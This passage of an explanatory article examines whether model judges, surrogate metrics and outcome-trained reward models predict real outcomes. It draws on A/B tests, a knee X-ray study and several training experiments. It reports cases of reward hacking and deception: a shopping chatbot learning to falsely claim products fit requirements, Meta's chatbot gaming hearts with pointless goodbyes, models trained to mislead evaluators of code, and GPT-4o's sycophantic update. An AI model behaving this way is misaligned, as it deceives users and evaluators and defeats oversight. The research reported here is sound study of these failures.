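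The judge's ratings barely predicted the clicks. After correction for noise, the squared correlation between the effects on ratings and the effects on clicks was 0.023. Noise can't explain the weak relationship, because the reliabilities were 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. To qualify for shipping, a headline would have needed a rating 134 points higher than its rival's, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change needed an A/B test under the rule.

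This was a successful test of the rule's caution, but it is weak evidence of how well models can predict clicks. The judge rated informativeness, and a headline that gives away the story may well attract fewer clicks. A judge that forecast clicks directly might do better, although the attempts to pick winning web pages from screenshots were not encouraging. Schultzberg also examined ten kinds of headline change separately, but each had only 9 to 27 cases, too few to establish whether the ratings worked for any of them.

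### Early outcomes as surrogates

Researchers have had more success with surrogates that are early versions of the outcome. Athey and colleagues combine several into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome that a model predicts from people's early results. In the simplest version, each surrogate $k$ gets a weight $\gamma_k$ from a regression on other people whose long-term outcomes are known. The estimated long-term effect is then

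$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_k \gamma_k\,\tau_k$$

where $\tau_k$ is the treatment's effect on surrogate $k$. Besides a fair comparison between the treated and untreated groups, this requires Prentice's fourth condition and what Athey and colleagues call comparability. The early results must predict the later ones in the same way in both sets of people.

The researchers tested the index on a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside those long-term results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters, using weights estimated from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

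| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment | Long-term effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Six quarters were enough for a good estimate, while the early effect alone was almost twice the true long-term effect. But the nine-year results were needed to find out that six quarters were enough and three were not. The comparability test also failed at six quarters, so the estimate was accurate even though one of its assumptions was apparently false. Without Prentice's condition, the data would have been compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have worked in several studies.

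Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested the method on nine long-running trials in developing countries. It underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some of the benefit did not pass through the available surrogates. But its standard errors were about half as large as those of estimates based on the actual long-term outcomes.

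Netflix has tested the approach on far more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average result over 63 days. The tests covered 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The predictions and the 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but that figure makes the index look better than it is, because most versions had no significant effect. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit over the 63 days and none was significantly harmful. The index identified 65% of all versions with a significant benefit.

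Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile even though they miss some improvements. A company that finds 65% of the good changes needs about 1.54 times as many experiments (1 / 0.65) to find the same number of good changes, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many.

These results don't transfer directly to model judges. Netflix predicted a metric over 63 days from the same metric's first two weeks, which are part of those 63 days. A judge's score measures something different from the outcome and comes from stored tasks, before any user has tried the change.

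Early behaviour can also be a poor guide to long-term effects, particularly when a change affects quality. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought short-term and long-term effects seldom have opposite signs, but named content quality as one exception. Facebook switched off some filters for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to grow by three months. A model judge that recognised clickbait might have predicted the long-term effects better than the early viewing figures did, though nobody in these studies tested one.

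### Proxy metrics chosen from past experiments

A company can also use its past experiments to choose the surrogate. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy metric as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

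$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. The noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new experiment, and the signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across experiments.

According to this formula, the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. For example, one metric might be well aligned but noisy, with $\rho = 0.9$ and eight times as much noise as signal, while another is steadier, with $\rho = 0.5$ and half as much noise as signal. In a small experiment, the steadier metric is the better proxy because the formula gives it 0.41 and the well-aligned metric 0.30. With ten times as many users, the noise variance falls to a tenth and the well-aligned metric becomes the better proxy, with 0.67 compared to 0.49. Likewise,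 a judge that tracks outcomes closely but gives erratic scores may be worth using only when the team can score many tasks.

Tripuraneni and colleagues combined three metrics, with weights that depended on the size of each experiment. On tests they had held back, the combination had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric and 0.28 for an earlier way of combining them. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of 0.30 still leaves most of the variation in long-term effects unexplained. Netflix still found a combined metric useful enough to adopt. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company checked a new proxy against 123 past tests and then calculated it for 257.

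Few companies have enough suitable experiments to do this well. Sigerson and colleagues point out that learning the weights from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are metrics in the combination. Teams also tend to stop tests early when a change is clearly harmful, so their records contain little evidence about the changes it is most important for a surrogate to catch. A practical advantage of model judges is that a company can use a new one to score old versions, as Schultzberg did with Upworthy's headlines. If the company has kept those versions and their A/B test results, it can start building a record without waiting for new experiments.

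## Can judges be trained on outcomes, and does their accuracy survive optimisation?

Developers who want a judge to predict outcomes can train it on outcomes from the start, instead of training it to imitate human opinion and correcting it afterwards. A study of knee X-rays shows how much this can help.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a five-level scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that much of their pain comes from outside the knee, for instance from stress. Another is that the grades don't measure everything in the knee that causes pain.

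Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested this by training a neural network for images, not a language model, on 25,049 knee X-rays. Its main task was to predict how much pain the patient reported in that knee, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100. They then compared its predictions with radiologists' grades for 1,295 other patients.

| Adjusted for | Gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
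|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gaps than the grades did between richer and poorer patients (32% versus 16%) and between patients with and without a degree (30% versus 8%).

A model trained on radiologists' grades could not have found this, because it would learn to score two knees alike if they looked the same to radiologists, even if one usually hurt more. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record accounted for only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network was also using something else in the images. Pierson and colleagues could not determine what it was.

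The radiologists' work was still useful, because the network learned to predict their grades and the other recorded features as a secondary task, which guided it towards medically relevant parts of the image. When the training data included Black patients, the network explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times when equally large training sets excluded them.

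A patient's report of pain is an outcome, much as a listener's amusement is the outcome of a joke, because relieving pain is a main purpose of treatment. The report is still subjective, and two people with similar knees may describe their pain differently. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it was not just detecting race. Its predictions were associated with severe pain at later visits, even after adjusting for pain at the first visit.

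The predictions still explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. If doctors used the predictions to decide who might need surgery, the share of Black patients' knees that could qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether those extra patients would benefit.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

A person who rates a conversation with a chatbot as soon as it ends has to guess how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot can raise its rating by making the rater too optimistic. The paper proposes hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees simulated consequences of the advice before giving a score.

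They tried it on a shopping assistant. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose from three products, but only the chatbot can see the full product details. The training works as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The same language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the television has 8K resolution.
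3. The simulated customer compares two such experiences, including the consequences, and chooses the better service.
4. The developers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

Ordinary training on feedback leaves out the second step. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods by calculating a "true utility" for each customer. It is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,600 when \$1,400 would have been enough gives 0.88. The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama 2, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

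| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet their satisfaction was almost perfect. Hindsight feedback removed most of this problem, but customers still did only slightly better than if they had bought nothing.

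The last row of the table shows what happens when the simulator is less accurate. Random errors do limited damage. Suppose one way of advising customers leads to a suitable purchase 70% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If the simulator reports the wrong result one time in five, the apparent success rates are 62% and 44%, so the better advice still scores higher. The chatbot also gains nothing by making false claims, as long as the simulator predicts the consequences without reading the conversation.

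A consistent error is more dangerous. If simulated pupils learned from every clear explanation, an AI tutor trained on them would learn to explain everything, regardless of what real pupils needed. In the shopping task, the simulator only has to check a product's features, but a language model simulating learning or recovery would have to rely on assumptions about teaching or medicine. Such assumptions caused errors when models rated maths lessons.

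The simulation must also look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues assume that a benefit counts for less the later it comes, with its weight multiplied by $\gamma$ in each period. Stopping after $N$ periods can then miss at most a share

$$\gamma^{N+1}$$

of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, that is 31% after 10 periods and 4% after 30. A customer soon learns a television's resolution, but a simulation of a year's tutoring would have to stay accurate for much longer.

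A study with 200 people supported the main result. Each person shopped with one of two chatbots, rated it, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and then rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

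The chatbots' first ratings were indistinguishable, so a judge that copied them would have rated the chatbots equally. Participants were given requirements, could ask only about the required feature and the price, and received answers generated in advance. The study is therefore a better test of whether people notice misleading advice than of how they shop.

### Tutors trained on a student's next answer

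A student's next answer comes much sooner than a test result. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used predictions of that answer to train an AI tutor. At each point in a maths dialogue, they collected replies from a human tutor and three language models and gave each reply a score:

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)r$$

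Here $y$ is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, and $r$ is GPT-4o's mark for teaching quality, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The weight $\lambda$ was usually 0.5. When two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring reply.

In one dialogue, a student works out the profit on strawberries that cost \$50 a dozen and sell for \$30 per half dozen. GPT-4o gave the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which the student had a predicted 59% chance of getting right. The trained tutor first asked the student to work out half of \$50, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer to 84%. Both replies got full marks for teaching, so their combined scores were 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for the trained tutor.

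Over the whole test set, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own.

The trained tutor improved its score mainly by asking more manageable questions, and it is unclear whether students would learn more from it. Breaking a problem into steps can be good teaching, but a tutor could also raise its score by asking questions too easy to teach anything. The teaching mark is meant to discourage this, though it is a model judge's opinion.

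The same predictor supplied the reward and measured the result, so the 65% shows that the tutor learned to score well on the predictor, but not that the predictor stayed accurate on the tutor's new questions. On the original dialogues, the predictor gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one 76% of the time.

GPT-3.5 played the students in the original dialogues, so even the recorded answers did not come from people. Two university students ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained tutor first, but they barely agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.06). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation and have released their code for researchers who have access to students.

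### Hearts from Meta's users

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions. Users of its AI assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. If the share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. The association was weaker for thumbs-up reactions.

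The reward model was very good at predicting which versions of the assistant would receive more hearts. Across ten versions, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. This is evidence about changes to a product, which a company needs when deciding on a release. But with only ten versions, the interval around the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta also had not trained any of the versions to attract hearts.

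Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. They gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

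The goodbyes came from a pattern in the data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot exploited it. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

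The reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. The safety reward was supposed to compensate, but safety scores still fell somewhat. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where pleasing the user is most easily confused with helping.

The reward model correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts. But hearts were meant to indicate lasting satisfaction, and the A/B test can't show whether that improved. Han and colleagues suspect that the goodbyes please people in the short term but reduce longer-term use.

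### Why training can undo a good correlation

A judge can be accurate on existing replies and fail on the replies that a system learns to write for it. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a reply's quality and its charm, and charm does nothing for the user. Among existing replies, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and charm 0.3, and the two are unrelated. The score then correlates with quality at

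$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2}} = 0.96$$

This judge works well for picking the best of four existing replies. If quality and charm follow normal distributions, the chosen reply will on average be about one standard deviation better in quality than a random one. But training changes the replies themselves. If charm is easier to improve than quality, the system may learn to write replies with 3 points more charm and half a point less quality, which raises the average score by 2.5 points even though the replies are worse. The correlation of 0.96 didn't reveal this problem because it was measured before training, when charm hardly varied.

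This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A judge trained on outcomes is still vulnerable to this because it may reward things that accompany good outcomes without causing them, as the goodbyes accompanied hearts.

Developers usually try to limit the problem by penalising a system for moving too far from its starting point. For each reply, they maximise

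$$\text{reward} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the new and old systems would write that reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that has become ten times as likely costs 0.23 points of reward. Meta used a penalty of this kind, and the goodbyes still became four times as common. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. This might stop pointless goodbyes, provided that the helpfulness score is reliable.

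*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can also make human evaluators less accurate. In one experiment, a model wrote programs and people had ten minutes to decide whether each was correct. The evaluators typically tried only a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, so by the usual standard it was a good substitute for a human rater.

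Human evaluators approved 14 percentage points more of the model's programs after it was trained, but hardly any more of the programs were correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators approved 30% of the earlier programs and 48% of the later ones. The later programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In two experiments with questions about long stories, approval rose by 6 and 9 points, but the model's answers were hardly more accurate.

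Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

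Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

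The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can make models mislead people, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The corrected story experiment shows that optimising a learned reward doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Much depends on whether the judge has enough information to recognise a correct answer and whether the system can produce one. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

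### The GPT-4o rollback

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' reactions has led real products to mislead people. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

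OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company did not isolate how much the thumbs reward contributed. In an earlier statement that Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

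OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had reacted well. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B test looks good.

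The A/B test was not an independent check on the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage, so if users gave flattery a thumbs-up, both the reward and the test would count it as an improvement. Audits after a release can have the same problem unless they measure an outcome that the developers did not use in training. In the trial of flattering advice by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, the harm showed up in people's satisfaction with their other relationships, not in their opinion of the AI.

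### The cost of outcome labels

Collecting enough outcomes can require a very heavily used product. At one heart per thousand replies, Meta needed about 100 million replies to get its 100,000 examples. Even with a million prompts per version, the interval around the estimated 9.7% rise in hearts ran from 0.7% to 19%. Han and colleagues warn that reward models have much more trouble with slower signals such as retention, which may have little to do with any particular reply.

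Users' behaviour can also mislead because many satisfied people do nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a visible reaction, such as copying an answer, as the product of two things:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to react. Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and 80% like a reply in a casual chat, but 50% of satisfied users copy the factual answer and 5% copy the chat reply. Then 40% of all users copy the factual answer and 4% copy the chat reply, so a simple reward model trained on copying would learn that factual answers are ten times as good. Dividing each rate by the share of satisfied users who copy would recover the 80%, but the developer has to estimate that share without seeing who was satisfied.

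Such a correction recovers what users liked, which may differ from what helped them. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on feedback from real conversations. Its models with 4 or 8 billion parameters beat some conventional ones with 70 billion on benchmarks of human preferences and correct answers, but this doesn't show that they predict what happens to users.

Outcome data can also be confounded. If an AI tutor gives long explanations mainly to struggling pupils, a judge trained on later test results may learn that long explanations are harmful. Choosing between replies at random avoids this, but some pupils will then receive replies the company expects to be worse.

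Outcomes can also be private. To train a judge of medical advice on patients' health, a developer would have to link patients' conversations to their medical records. Pierson and colleagues could use anonymised data from volunteers in a research study, but a company would need its users' permission, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. Scarlatos and colleagues chose a small open model partly because using a company's model can mean giving up control of students' data. Simulated consequences avoid both the delay and the privacy problem, but they replace the real outcome with a model's prediction of it.

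The outcomes that are easiest to collect often reflect the company's interests more than the user's. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, a shop that trained its assistant on completed sales would have counted every unsuitable purchase as a success. Training on retention could reward a companion chatbot for making people attached to it. The warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial did make people attached, with no detectable benefit to their emotional health. A shop could reduce the conflict by counting a sale only if the customer keeps the product after the return period, but it would have to wait weeks for each label.
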